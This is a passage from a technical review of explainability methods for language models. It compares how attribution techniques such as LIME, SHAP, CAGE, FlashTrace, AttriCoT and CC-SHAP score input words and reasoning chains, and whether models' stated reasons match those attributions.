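LIME and the two SHAP variants beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness throughout. The paper reports that they also had consistently better sufficiency, but LIME and log-odds SHAP were slightly worse than leave-one-out on inference. The best explainer for the emergency notes was LIME in probabilities and Kernel SHAP in log-odds.

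Across four models, log-odds SHAP beat ordinary Kernel SHAP when the audit measured comprehensiveness in log-odds (p = 0.004), but the two did not differ significantly when it used probabilities (p = 0.606). This looks like another case of an explainer doing well on a test that resembles it.

The scale matters most under saturation, when the probability is so close to 1 that losing evidence barely changes it. To test explainers under this condition, the audit added a secret rule to the model's instructions. The model had to treat a routine note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt", so the right attribution was known in advance. The table gives the share of the code words that each explainer ranked at the top when the model obeyed the rule.

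| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Log-odds SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words is enough | 71% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Any of three words is enough | 64% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Both words are necessary | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

When one code word was enough, removing another changed little, so leave-one-out missed many of them. LIME had the same problem and did even worse with three words. Each rule had only 26 to 28 cases, but the differences under the "any of three" rule are large.

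A chain that repeats the evidence creates the same kind of redundancy, so we might expect adding one to a classifier's input to reduce LIME's faithfulness more than SHAP's. The compliance study found the opposite for RoBERTa. Either redundancy was not the main influence there, or Partition SHAP handles it less well than Kernel SHAP.

### A test that rewarded keeping more words

Some tests use the values of the attribution scores as well as their order. In the "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, every word gets a score between 0 and 1, which is its probability of staying in the text for sufficiency and of being removed for comprehensiveness.

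The resulting bias towards explainers that keep more of the text can be large. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* tested explainers on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. Random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, where higher is better. Integrated gradients kept 18 words and had a soft sufficiency of 0.089.

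The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words and sᵢ is the score of word i. Suppose one explainer gives three words scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them the squares, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16. The first keeps 1.8 words on average and the second only 1.16, although both rank the words in the same order. For any given π, the correction turns both into the same set of scores. The researchers repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

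After correction, random scores had the lowest soft sufficiency on those film reviews. But the rankings of explainers still depended on the model. Averaged over five datasets, gradient times input had a corrected soft comprehensiveness of 0.878 with Llama, well above 0.779 for random scores. With Mistral 7B, it scored 0.493, just below 0.499 for random scores. Value zeroing, which blanks out the representation of one word at a time inside the model, scored below random with Llama (0.766) but above it with Mistral (0.516).

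The paper's own explainer, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, came first on this measure with both models, but two things make that result less secure. The researchers chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses by picking the setting that scored best for each model and dataset. Its lead with Llama also depends on one dataset of yes/no questions, where scores are several times higher than on the others. When the other four datasets are averaged, value zeroing ranks first with Llama, at 0.568, and Grad-ELLM ranks fourth, at 0.550.

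The compliance study used ordinary deletion, so this bias can't have affected it. If a study of reasoning chains used the soft tests, it would need the correction for each model as well as for each explainer, because a chain could change the average score.

### Could Partition SHAP's grouping cause the reversal?

Partition SHAP divides credit first between groups of neighbouring tokens and then within them. Adding a reasoning chain changes which tokens are neighbours, and this might explain why Partition SHAP behaved differently from LIME. Only a small calculation supports this hypothesis.

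Suppose an input contains the evidence, a chain that repeats it, and the claim, in that order. The classifier outputs 1 if its input includes the claim and at least one statement of the evidence, and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Evidence | Copy in the chain | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Partition SHAP, evidence grouped with copy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Partition SHAP, copy grouped with claim | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

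Without the chain, the evidence and the claim would each get 0.50, but with it the evidence gets 0.25 or 0, depending on where the tree divides the text. In the last row, Partition SHAP first compares the evidence with the copy and the claim taken together. Those two already produce an output of 1, so the evidence appears to add nothing.

Comprehensiveness would be the same for all three rankings in this example, because each puts the claim first and removing the claim reduces the output to 0. In a real text, important evidence that scores zero could rank below many words with slight effects. Coarser scores on the longer input could worsen the ranking further by moving filler words into the top 10% of tokens.

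Comprehensiveness rose on Legal-BERT even with Partition SHAP, which counts against a simple version of this hypothesis. Researchers could test the hypothesis by explaining the same classifiers with Kernel SHAP, or by giving Partition SHAP a tree that follows the boundaries between statements. If the reversal on RoBERTa persisted, grouping wouldn't be the cause.

### Models that read a chain and models that write one

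The compliance study's attributions cover only encoders. In an encoder, every word of the input can affect how the model represents every other word. A supplied chain can therefore add evidence and also change what the existing evidence contributes.

Decoders, the kind of model behind chatbots, process text from left to right, so a word can influence only what follows it. The decision models in the November 2026 audit are built on decoders and can answer two questions about a text in one request. In 22.4% of cases, Tev1-0.8B answered the yes/no question differently when it came second than when it was asked alone, compared with 0.9% when it came first. The position of a supplied chain in a decoder's input might matter in a similar way.

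A decoder can also write the chain, which makes deletion-based explainers much slower. The audit ran each model on 512 altered copies of a text. This took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds with the fast decision models and 4 to 41 minutes with Gemma 4 8B, a general-purpose model that had to write out an answer or a chain for every copy. Researchers who study chain-writing models therefore have a strong reason to choose faster explainers, so a difference in results between encoders and decoders could easily be due to the explainers.

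That contrast can't explain why BERT, RoBERTa and Legal-BERT gave different results, because all three are encoders. Legal-BERT was the only one whose comprehensiveness clearly rose with every explainer. It was also the smallest and the only one pretrained on legal text. Three classifiers are too few to separate the effects of size and pretraining from each other or from chance.

### Swapping features between prompts

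Chen, Plaat and van Stein offer some evidence in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* that a model's size matters. They gave two decoders, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, school mathematics problems from the dataset GSM8K, using two prompts. One contained only the problem. The other, which they call the chain-of-thought prompt, put three examples with step-by-step solutions before the problem.

The researchers took the model's internal values from an early layer at the last token of each prompt and used sparse autoencoders to express them as features. They then copied some feature values from the run with worked examples into the run without examples, computed the remaining layers, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

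In the larger model, copying features this way made the correct answer more probable. With one version of the autoencoder, copying just two features raised the answer's log-probability by more than 3.2. In the smaller model, the effects ranged from large gains to large losses, and copying more features usually made the results worse.

In the larger model, features were also easier to describe under the chain-of-thought prompt. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and Chen and colleagues scored how well the description predicted when the feature was active. The average score was 0.056 with the prompt's worked examples and −0.013 without them (p = 0.004). For the smaller model, the averages were nearly the same with and without them, at 0.018 and 0.016. Even 0.056 is low, so most of the descriptions were poor.

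Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information in the larger model was spread over many moderately active features. Although fewer of the model's internal values were active with worked examples, as expected if chains concentrate the evidence, randomly chosen features often helped more than the features that differed most between the two runs. If the information was this spread out, an explanation that listed only the most prominent features would miss much of what mattered.

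The result could also come from differences in the two prompts' length and format rather than from the reasoning, because worked examples can teach a model what an answer should look like. A control prompt with three examples that gave only the final answers would have helped to rule this out. The autoencoders add another uncertainty, because Chen and colleagues trained separate ones for the two conditions, and swapping features by their position makes sense only if a single autoencoder encoded both runs.

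Chen and colleagues found that information from a prompt with worked reasoning affected the answer usefully in one model but not in another. They present this as evidence that chains make reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models, but the experiment doesn't support that broader claim. Neither model wrote a chain before the measurement, and the researchers did not compute attributions for the input words.

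### Tested explanations and conjectures

Researchers have shown, by proof or direct experiment, that explainers disagree because they examine different neighbourhoods, that a test can favour an explainer that alters text in the same way as the test does, and that saturation makes leave-one-out and LIME miss redundant words. However, they studied models other than the compliance classifiers, and none of them added a reasoning chain and saw an explainer's score reverse.

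Possible causes of the reversals include Partition SHAP's grouping, redundancy between the chain and the evidence, and differences in size or pretraining between the classifiers, but these are all conjectures. The Pythia study makes an effect of size plausible, but it compared two decoders on a different task, and in the compliance study the smallest classifier had the most consistent rise in comprehensiveness.

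There may also be nothing to explain, since Ikhwantri and Marijan report no repeated training runs and the difference on RoBERTa could be chance.

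## What happens to input attributions when the model writes the chain itself?

The compliance classifiers received their chains as part of the input, but a generative model writes its own chain between the question and the answer. By the time it predicts the answer, the chain already contains much of the reasoning, so an explainer applied only to that prediction may attribute it mostly to the chain and very little to the question.

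### Lower but steadier scores

In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) compared attributions with and without chains. Each prompt contained eight questions with answers, followed by a new question. In the chain-of-thought version, the eight answers came with short explanations, which led the model to write one too. The researchers mainly tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and repeated the tests on the smaller GPT-Neo and GPT-2 XL. They used 50 questions from each of four datasets, which covered film review sentiment, coins that people flip or leave alone, school mathematics and common sense.

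The researchers scored tokens with gradient times input and with the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of a token's gradients. Each method had an ordinary version, which explains why the model gave its answer, and a contrastive version, which explains why it gave that answer instead of another, such as "positive" instead of "negative". The researchers then looked at the question words they had labelled as relevant, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem.

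Wu and colleagues expected chains to raise the scores of these words. With GPT-J, the scores fell on all four datasets and with all four methods. They suggest that the worked examples and the chain diluted the scores by giving the model more tokens to attend to. But gradient scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so adding tokens doesn't automatically lower the scores of the others. Another possibility is that relevant words influenced the answer mainly by shaping the chain.

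The scores also became steadier when the model wrote a chain. When the researchers reworded the coin and mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the scores of relevant words changed less with a chain, except for GPT-Neo on the coin questions. They also ran five questions from each dataset 20 times with some randomness in the model's output, and the scores clustered more tightly with chains.

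### Why steady scores need not be faithful

Steady attributions are a good sign only if the model's own process is equally steady. An explainer that always gave the first word a score of 1 and every other word 0 would be perfectly steady, whatever the model did. If a rewording makes the model rely on different words, a faithful attribution has to change too. Likewise, some of the repeated runs ended in different answers, and the words that led to one answer may not be those that led to another.

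The scores may also be steadier partly because they are lower. Suppose a word scores 1.0 in the original question and 1.5 in the reworded one, and a chain divides both scores by ten. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, but the second score is still 50% higher than the first. Wu and colleagues compared absolute sizes, and they present the much smaller scores with chains as further support for their conclusion. Comparing percentage changes would have been more informative.

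The study did not remove words to check whether the attribution scores predicted the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show whether chains made the attributions more or less faithful. The models were also poor reasoners. GPT-J solved one of the 50 mathematics problems without a chain and two with a chain, so nearly all the mathematics scores are for wrong answers.

Its answers didn't always follow from its chains either. On the commonsense questions, the right answer appeared in 23 chains, but the model then answered seven of those questions wrong. In one case, it wrote that only a cupboard is a small door, then chose option C, "kitchen".

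### The last step gets the most credit

The pattern of attribution is clearer in a more capable model. *What Really Counts?* (Ferrao, Basar and colleagues, 2025) studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 250 school mathematics problems in each of five languages. It used ContextCite, which works much like LIME but removes and scores whole reasoning steps instead of words.

In all five languages, the step just before the answer most often had the highest score. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the scores, with the first step at position 0 and the last at position 1. The slope of this line shows how much importance rises over the whole chain.

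| Language | Accuracy with a chain | Slope, correct answers | Slope, incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.2% | 5.24 | 6.54 |
| French | 48.8% | 4.59 | 4.47 |
| German | 37.6% | 4.98 | 5.27 |
| Chinese | 35.2% | 4.96 | 4.44 |
| Bengali | 3.6% | 9.31 | 12.73 |

Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the last step gets too much emphasis, particularly when the answer is wrong. The slopes support the claim about wrong answers in only three of the languages. The clearest case, Bengali, is also the least reliable, because the model got only nine Bengali problems right and its chains averaged about one step. The analysis also excluded every response that broke the required format, including 46% of the English responses.

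They also argue that the emphasis on the last step casts doubt on whether the chains are faithful, but a model that follows its steps would produce the same pattern. In one of the problems, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The model might first work out that the cans hold 6 balls, then that 5 + 6 = 11. When ContextCite removes the last step, the 11 disappears from the text, but when it removes the first, the 11 is still there for the model to copy. The first step therefore looks unimportant even if the model needed it to write the last one.

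A small case study, with eight problems per language in English, French and German, used gradients and again found that the last step mattered most. The researchers also changed the questions, for example by writing that Roger does *not* buy the cans. Accuracy on these negated questions was only 25%, and the model sometimes gave the answer to the original question. The gradient scores rank the steps of the chain, not the words of the question, so they can't show whether the model took account of "not".

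### How the chain absorbs credit

The chain also draws attribution away from the question. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* calls this absorption and tests it on a task in which a model must follow a series of variable assignments scattered through a long text. Qwen-3 8B answered correctly both with and without a chain. As the chain grew longer, its share of the total attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%.

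The chain also made the ranking of the input words worse. Lower scores alone would be harmless if the relevant words still ranked highest, so the researchers ranked only the input tokens and checked how many of the relevant ones were in the top 10%. This recovery rate fell from 26% with a direct answer to below 10% with a chain.

This is one of the few direct comparisons of how well an explainer works with and without a chain, and its result goes against the idea that chains help. But the comparison used a single example, and the paper's main text and appendix name different explainers.

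A question from the dataset MorehopQA shows why the order can get worse. The model has to find the first name of the director of a 2004 film in which Kam Heskin plays Paige Morgan, then count the letters in that name, leaving out the first and the last. According to the text, the film is *The Prince and Me* and its director is Martha Coolidge, so the answer is 4 ("arth"). Once the model has written "Martha" in its chain, it needs only that word to count the letters. The sentences about Heskin and Coolidge then have little direct effect on the answer, so small, incidental influences can decide how they rank against irrelevant sentences.

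### Direct and total influence

The solution is to give an input word credit for its effect on the chain as well as its direct effect on the answer. For a word w, an answer t and chain tokens c:

total(w → t) = direct(w → t) + Σ over all c of [ direct(c → t) × total(w → c) ]

Suppose 0.1 of the credit for an answer goes to word A, 0.1 to word B and 0.8 to one chain token. Of the credit for that chain token, 0.9 goes to A and 0.1 to B.

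| Word | Direct | Through the chain token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.18 |

The direct scores are tied, but A's total influence is more than four times B's. An explainer that ignores the chain and rescales the direct scores would give each word half the credit.

When the chain has more tokens, the rule adds up the contributions of every route from the word to the answer. If A affects one chain token, which affects another, which affects the answer, the rule multiplies the three shares to get that route's contribution.

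This multiplication can go wrong when a step contains more than one piece of information. Suppose the model writes "Martha Coolidge directed the 2004 film", and half of that step comes from a sentence that names the director and half from a sentence that gives the year. The letter count depends only on the name, but if we treat the step as a single unit, the sentence about the year gets half of the step's credit.

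### Attribution graphs

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, apply the rule in a method called CAGE. It can build on any explainer that scores the influence of earlier text on a single prediction:

1. Score the influence of all the earlier text, including the chain so far, on each part of the output.
2. Change negative scores to zero, then divide the scores for each part by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
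3. Put the results in a matrix A, with a row for each part of the text and a column for each part that might have influenced it. The rows for the prompt contain only zeros.
4. Calculate the total influences, Y = A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

The last formula is short for A + A² + A³ and so on. A contains the direct influences, A² the influences that pass through one intermediate part, and A³ those that pass through two. The series ends because later text can't influence earlier text.

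The first step takes most of the computation because the explainer has to compute attributions for every part of the output, not just the answer. Walker and Ewetz reduce this by working with sentences instead of tokens. Once the matrix is complete, they can explain any sentence in the output with little further computation.

CAGE was tested with five explainers on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The baseline was row attribution, which keeps only the prompt's direct scores. The tests remove prompt sentences one at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and measure the probability of the original output. RISE averages these probabilities, and lower is better. MAS adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores don't match the sizes of the changes in probability.

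On MorehopQA and a task of listing facts from the prompt, CAGE beat row attribution in all 40 comparisons for the two larger models, by 11% on average. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on mathematics problems, by 16% on average, and in all 40 on the first two tasks with the smaller models.

These results are not fully independent, because MAS includes RISE in its formula. Any improvement also counts as a win, however small. With an explainer that removes sentences, CAGE lowered RISE for Llama 3 3B on mathematics from 0.289 to 0.213, but with context length probing on the fact-listing task, it lowered RISE for Qwen 3 8B only from 0.185 to 0.184. Still, CAGE would be unlikely to improve the scores every time if tracing influence through the chain made no difference.

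CAGE did slightly less well on a test with known relevant sentences. Walker and Ewetz inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of mathematics problems. They counted how many of the original sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, and its biggest gain was from 0.196 to 0.458. This measure assumes that every original sentence matters about equally, which isn't true of every problem. An attribution that correctly gave one sentence most of the credit would score badly.

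CAGE also removes negative scores, so it ignores text that made a step less likely. And because the scores in each row add up to 1, the prompt always ends up with all the credit, even for a step that came mostly from what the model learned in training. If the model recalls that Paris is the capital of France, for example, CAGE still divides all the credit for that step among the earlier text.

Walker and Ewetz argue that both restrictions are necessary because scores can otherwise grow out of control or cancel out. On MorehopQA with Qwen 3 8B and the sentence-removal explainer, RISE was 0.186 with both restrictions and 0.214 with neither, compared with 0.241 for row attribution. But with an explainer that combines attention and integrated gradients, CAGE did slightly better when the rows did not have to add up to 1 (0.346 instead of 0.351). This contradicts the paper's statement that relaxing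 either restriction consistently worsens results.

### FlashTrace

CAGE becomes slow when a model writes thousands of tokens and we want a score for each one. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* offers a faster method, FlashTrace, which explains many output tokens at once.

It relies on the way transformers combine information. Each layer of the network represents a token as a list of numbers, y, which is a sum of contributions from different sources, including earlier tokens. FlashTrace scores each contribution z by how much smaller y would be without it:

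proximity(z, y) = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

The symbol ‖y‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values in y. If y is (3, 1) and z is (2, 0), subtracting z from y lowers the sum from 4 to 2, so the score is 2.

The usual approach repeats this calculation for every pair of source and output tokens. FlashTrace first adds up all the output tokens' representations, then scores each source token's contribution to the sum. Within each part of the attention mechanism, a source token sends the same list of numbers to every later token, multiplied by a different attention weight. FlashTrace can therefore add up the weights and do the most demanding calculation once per source token. For M output tokens and a text of N tokens, the main computation grows with N instead of M × N.

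To trace credit through the chain, FlashTrace works backwards:

1. Explain the answer, and divide the credit between the input and the chain.
2. Explain the chain, weighting each of its tokens by the credit it received in the first step.
3. Multiply the resulting input scores by the chain's share of the credit, and add them to the input scores from the first step.

In the earlier example, the first step gives 0.1 to each word and 0.8 to the chain. The second step splits the chain's credit between the words 0.9 to 0.1, so the final scores are again 0.82 and 0.18. With a longer chain, the second step leaves some credit on chain tokens. FlashTrace can repeat the process, but the researchers usually stopped after one round, so the final scores omit any credit left on the chain.

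FlashTrace explained 5,000 generated tokens in less than 20 seconds, while information flow routes (IFR), the fastest existing method tested, took more than 38 minutes. FlashTrace needs access to the model's internal values, unlike methods that only remove text.

FlashTrace improved most over other methods on the variable-tracking task. When the model had to follow ten assignments, FlashTrace ranked 51% of the relevant tokens in its top 10%, compared with 17% for the next-best method. When the model had to retrieve eight facts from a text, the figure was only 7.5%, about the same as for the best alternative.

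The evidence that tracing through the chain made FlashTrace itself more faithful is weak. These are the results on 100 MorehopQA questions that the model answered correctly (lower is better):

| Method | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | 0.146 | 0.228 |
| FlashTrace, answer only | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| FlashTrace, one round through the chain | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| FlashTrace, three rounds | 0.133 | 0.209 |
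| IFR traced through every chain token | 0.116 | 0.193 |

One round of tracing improved FlashTrace's MAS by only 0.004 and made its RISE slightly worse. FlashTrace had almost all of its lead over IFR without any tracing. The paper nevertheless describes the results without tracing as poor and the improvement from one round as significant.

The last row is better evidence for tracing. Applying IFR to every chain token and following the credit back improved RISE by about 20% and MAS by about 15%. This took 11.2 seconds per question, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace. Perhaps combining all the chain tokens into one target loses some of the detail that makes tracing useful.

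The tests may also favour methods that trace influence. They measure the probability of the chain and the answer together, whereas the researchers used the existing methods to explain the answer alone. A sentence that affects only the wording of the chain can therefore count as important in the test, even if the answer doesn't depend on it. The researchers didn't compare FlashTrace directly with CAGE, although IFR traced through every token takes a similar approach.

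### AttriCoT

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed a method that needs only the probabilities a model gives to its tokens. AttriCoT divides the question, the chain and the answer into units, which are usually sentences or steps, and scores the effect of each unit on every later one:

1. Remove one unit from the text.
2. Run the model once on what remains, and record the average log-probability of the tokens in each later unit.
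3. Put the unit back, and repeat for every other unit.
4. For each output unit, fit a linear model that predicts its log-probability from which earlier units are present. The coefficients are the scores.

A single run with one unit removed shows the effect on all later units, which reduces the compute needed. With 5 sentences in the question and 20 units in the output, 25 such runs are enough to estimate all 290 possible influences. In each run, the model only calculates the probability of existing text and doesn't have to write anything new.

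When AttriCoT removes one unit at a time and its linear model has no penalty for large coefficients, each unit's score is the fall in log-probability when that unit is removed. Like leave-one-out, AttriCoT can then miss a fact that appears in both the question and the chain. The variant AttriCoT-2x also removes random pairs of units, which can reveal some of these facts.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The five datasets covered school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. For each output unit, they removed the highest-scored earlier units, up to 20% of the total, and measured how far the output unit's log-probability fell. They report the area under the curve of these falls, so higher is better.

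| Method | GSM8K, DS-Llama-8B | GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | Logic puzzles, DS-Llama-8B | Logic puzzles, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 166.6 | 277.1 | 291.7 |
| AttriCoT-2x | 232.4 | 168.0 | 277.7 | 291.9 |
| Sentence masking from *Thought Anchors* | 195.6 | 161.3 | 273.7 | 292.4 |
| Best ranking by a prompted language model | 135.8 | 72.1 | 211.2 | 156.2 |

AttriCoT beat the sentence-masking method in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, where the difference was well within the margin of error. Prompting a language model to rank the units worked much worse, whether the researchers used the model that had written the chain or the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

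AttriCoT may outperform sentence masking partly because it uses the same measure as the test, the change in the log-probability of the text the model wrote. Sentence masking also removes one unit at a time, but it measures how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens shift. AttriCoT-2x used twice as many runs as AttriCoT but did only slightly better, so redundancy between units was either uncommon or hard to detect with random pairs.

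The question also keeps some influence as the chain grows. Wei and colleagues compared the average influence of the question's units with that of all the earlier units. The question's relative influence was highest at the start of the output and gradually fell, but it rose again between roughly the middle and the last fifth. They suggest that the models return to the question to check a possible answer, but they have not yet tested this. If they are right, direct scores for the question would be more informative at some points in the chain than at others.

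However, AttriCoT doesn't calculate the total influence of a question's words on the answer. In the example with words A and B, it would estimate the separate links to the chain token and the answer, but it wouldn't combine them into totals such as 0.82 and 0.18. One score might measure how much less probable a step becomes without word A, and another how much less probable the answer becomes without the step. These scores can't simply be multiplied, because removing word A makes the step less probable but doesn't remove it.

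### Better explainers or more explainable models?

The tests of CAGE, FlashTrace and AttriCoT compare different attributions for the same reasoning model. They give good evidence that an explainer should take into account any chain the model writes, but they don't show that a model with a chain is easier to explain than one without, because they didn't include models that answered directly.

The two comparisons that included direct answers do not settle the question. Wu and colleagues measured the size and steadiness of scores but not their faithfulness. In the variable-tracking example in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, the explainer's recovery rate for relevant words was 26% with a direct answer and lower with a chain, but the explainer did not trace credit through the chain. Tracing might bring the rate back to 26% or higher.

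A proper test could ask one model the same questions with and without a chain, using total scores when it writes one. All three methods were tested on the probability of text that the model had already written. If removing a sentence from the question makes the original chain less likely, the model may still reach the same answer in different words. Researchers should therefore have the model write several new chains for each altered question and count how often the answer changes. They could then check whether total scores with a chain predict those changes better than ordinary attributions predict changes in the model's direct answers.

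## Do the reasons a model states match its attributions better when it reasons first?

In the most direct comparison, a model's stated reasons usually matched its attributions slightly less well when it reasoned first. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) measured whether a model relies on the same input words when it explains an answer as when it produces the answer. For chat models, in 11 of 15 comparisons, the match was weaker with a reasoning chain than with an explanation written after the answer. Other researchers have made answers and explanations agree almost perfectly by training models to take both from one reasoning sequence, but much of that agreement may come from copying.

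### Two attributions for one answer

Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, applies SHAP to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the results:

1. Estimate the Shapley value φⱼ of each input token j for the answer.
2. Divide each value by the sum of all the absolute values, rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|. The ratios keep their signs but no longer depend on how confident the model was.
3. Calculate the same ratios for every token of the explanation, and average them.
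4. Compare the ratios for the prediction, C(P), with those for the explanation, C(E):

CC-SHAP = 1 − DIV(C(P) ‖ C(E))

DIV is the cosine distance, so a score of 1 means the input tokens contributed to both in the same proportions, and a score of −1 means the proportions were exactly opposite.

Suppose "joyous", "horses" and "carriage" contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer about the scrawny horses. If they contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.98. If they instead contribute 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, the order of importance is reversed, but CC-SHAP is still 0.46.

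The measure needs no edited inputs, and nobody has to judge whether an explanation mentions a particular word. It takes about four minutes of computing per example, even with a rough estimate of the Shapley values. For a text of 50 tokens, the method samples 101 of about 10¹⁵ possible subsets.

An explanation can get a high CC-SHAP score without naming the words that mattered. The score can be high, for example, when "joyous" leads the model to write only that the horses sound well cared for.

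### The match with and without chains

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models on 100 examples from each of five tasks. The table gives average CC-SHAP scores for the five chat models on three of those tasks: natural language inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, and answering two-option common-sense questions.

| Chat model | Inference, after answer | Inference, chain | Pronouns, after answer | Pronouns, chain | Common sense, after answer | Common sense, chain |
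|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 | −0.17 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The reasoning chain raised the score in two of the 15 comparisons and left it unchanged in two. All the scores are low, and with 100 examples per task, a difference like 0.15 versus 0.11 may mean little.

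The six models without chat training did better with chains in 11 of 18 comparisons. GPT-2 had the biggest gain, from 0.00 to 0.35 on the common-sense task. But it got 49% of those questions right both with and without a chain, which is no better than guessing.

Reasoning chains also made some of the chat models much less accurate. On the common-sense task, Llama 2 13B's accuracy fell from 94% to 48% and Mistral's from 94% to 62%. These results therefore compare accurate direct answers with much less accurate reasoned ones, and may not apply to models that reason well.

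The scores may also be lower because the reasoning chain receives much of the attribution that would otherwise go to the original input. CC-SHAP measures only the input's contributions, so it would scale up whatever small ones remained, including noise.

Parcalabescu and Frank found a similar pattern in later work with three models that also read images. The image mattered more to the explanations than to the answers, and the gap was wider for reasoning chains than for explanations written after the answer.

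### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that most tests of faithfulness, including their own, measure only self-consistency. The tests change a model's input or its chain, then check whether the outputs are still consistent with each other. A model could pass by using one mechanism to answer and a separate one to explain, as long as both responded to similar words. It could also use the same parameters for an answer and an explanation that contradict each other.

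The tests give very different results for the same model, though we would expect them to roughly agree if they all measured faithfulness. On natural language inference, the base version of Llama 2 7B passed 65% of the time on a test that inserts words into the input and 1% of the time on a test that adds a misleading hint. GPT-2 scored either 0% or 100% on every test of its chains, because its answers didn't respond to the changes the tests made.

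Parcalabescu and Frank call matching input contributions a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness. The match need not be perfect, however. A faithful explanation has to be a complete sentence, so a word like "horses" may contribute more to the explanation than it did to the answer, and nobody knows what score such an explanation should get.

Their criticism is weaker against narrower claims. If an explanation cites a word, and removing that word changes the answer, the explanation is right that the word affects the answer, whatever happens inside the model. The test can't show that the rest of the explanation is right.

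### Agreement in a larger sample

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compared attributions for more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. The study used two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, four sets of multiple-choice questions, and two faster attribution methods, LIME and a version of integrated gradients. The models explained their answers after giving them, so the study provides a baseline for reasoning chains but doesn't test them.

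Alongside cosine similarity, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation:

1 − 6 Σⱼ dⱼ² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of input tokens and dⱼ is the difference between token j's rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation. In the example where the order of the three words reversed, the rank correlation is −1, while the cosine similarity is 0.46.

On commonsense questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's explanations had an average rank correlation of 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with integrated gradients. The correlation also varied widely among explanations of the same answer. When the model wrote five for each answer, the worst had an average correlation of 0.05 with LIME and the best 0.32. A study of reasoning chains should therefore sample several explanations for each answer.

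Admoni and colleagues prefer rank correlation because it separates the best explanations from the worst more clearly. This doesn't show that it is more accurate, since random error in the attributions would also spread the scores out. They also write that rank correlations were consistently higher than cosine similarities, but for the larger model with LIME, the average rank correlation was lower on both sets of science questions.

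The match between stated reasons and attributions was about the same for right and wrong answers (0.186 and 0.182 for the larger model on the commonsense questions, with LIME). In the compliance study, comprehensiveness was much higher for correct predictions. A chain that only made a model more accurate would therefore be less likely to improve the match than to improve comprehensiveness, which is encouraging for comparisons of models with and without chains.

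### Asking the model which words mattered

A model can also give a simpler explanation by listing the important words in the input. In early tests, the faithfulness of these lists seemed to depend on the model. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) found in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that, on sentiment classification, these lists were the most faithful kind of explanation for Mistral, but not for Llama 2 or Falcon 40B.

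Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, suspected that such results came from models that could barely do the tasks. They prompted models to list the most important words and compared the lists with attributions. The tasks were natural language inference, checking claims against evidence, and identifying a person's medical profession from a biography. To test faithfulness, they masked the chosen words and counted how often the model's answer changed.

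Before fine-tuning, this test often couldn't work. On the first two tasks, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B gave the same label nearly every time, so masking the entire text changed fewer than 2% of their answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for ten epochs. The table shows how often masking changed Llama 3 8B's answers before and after fine-tuning.

| Task | Listed by the model | Gradient times input | Random words |
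|---|---|---|---|
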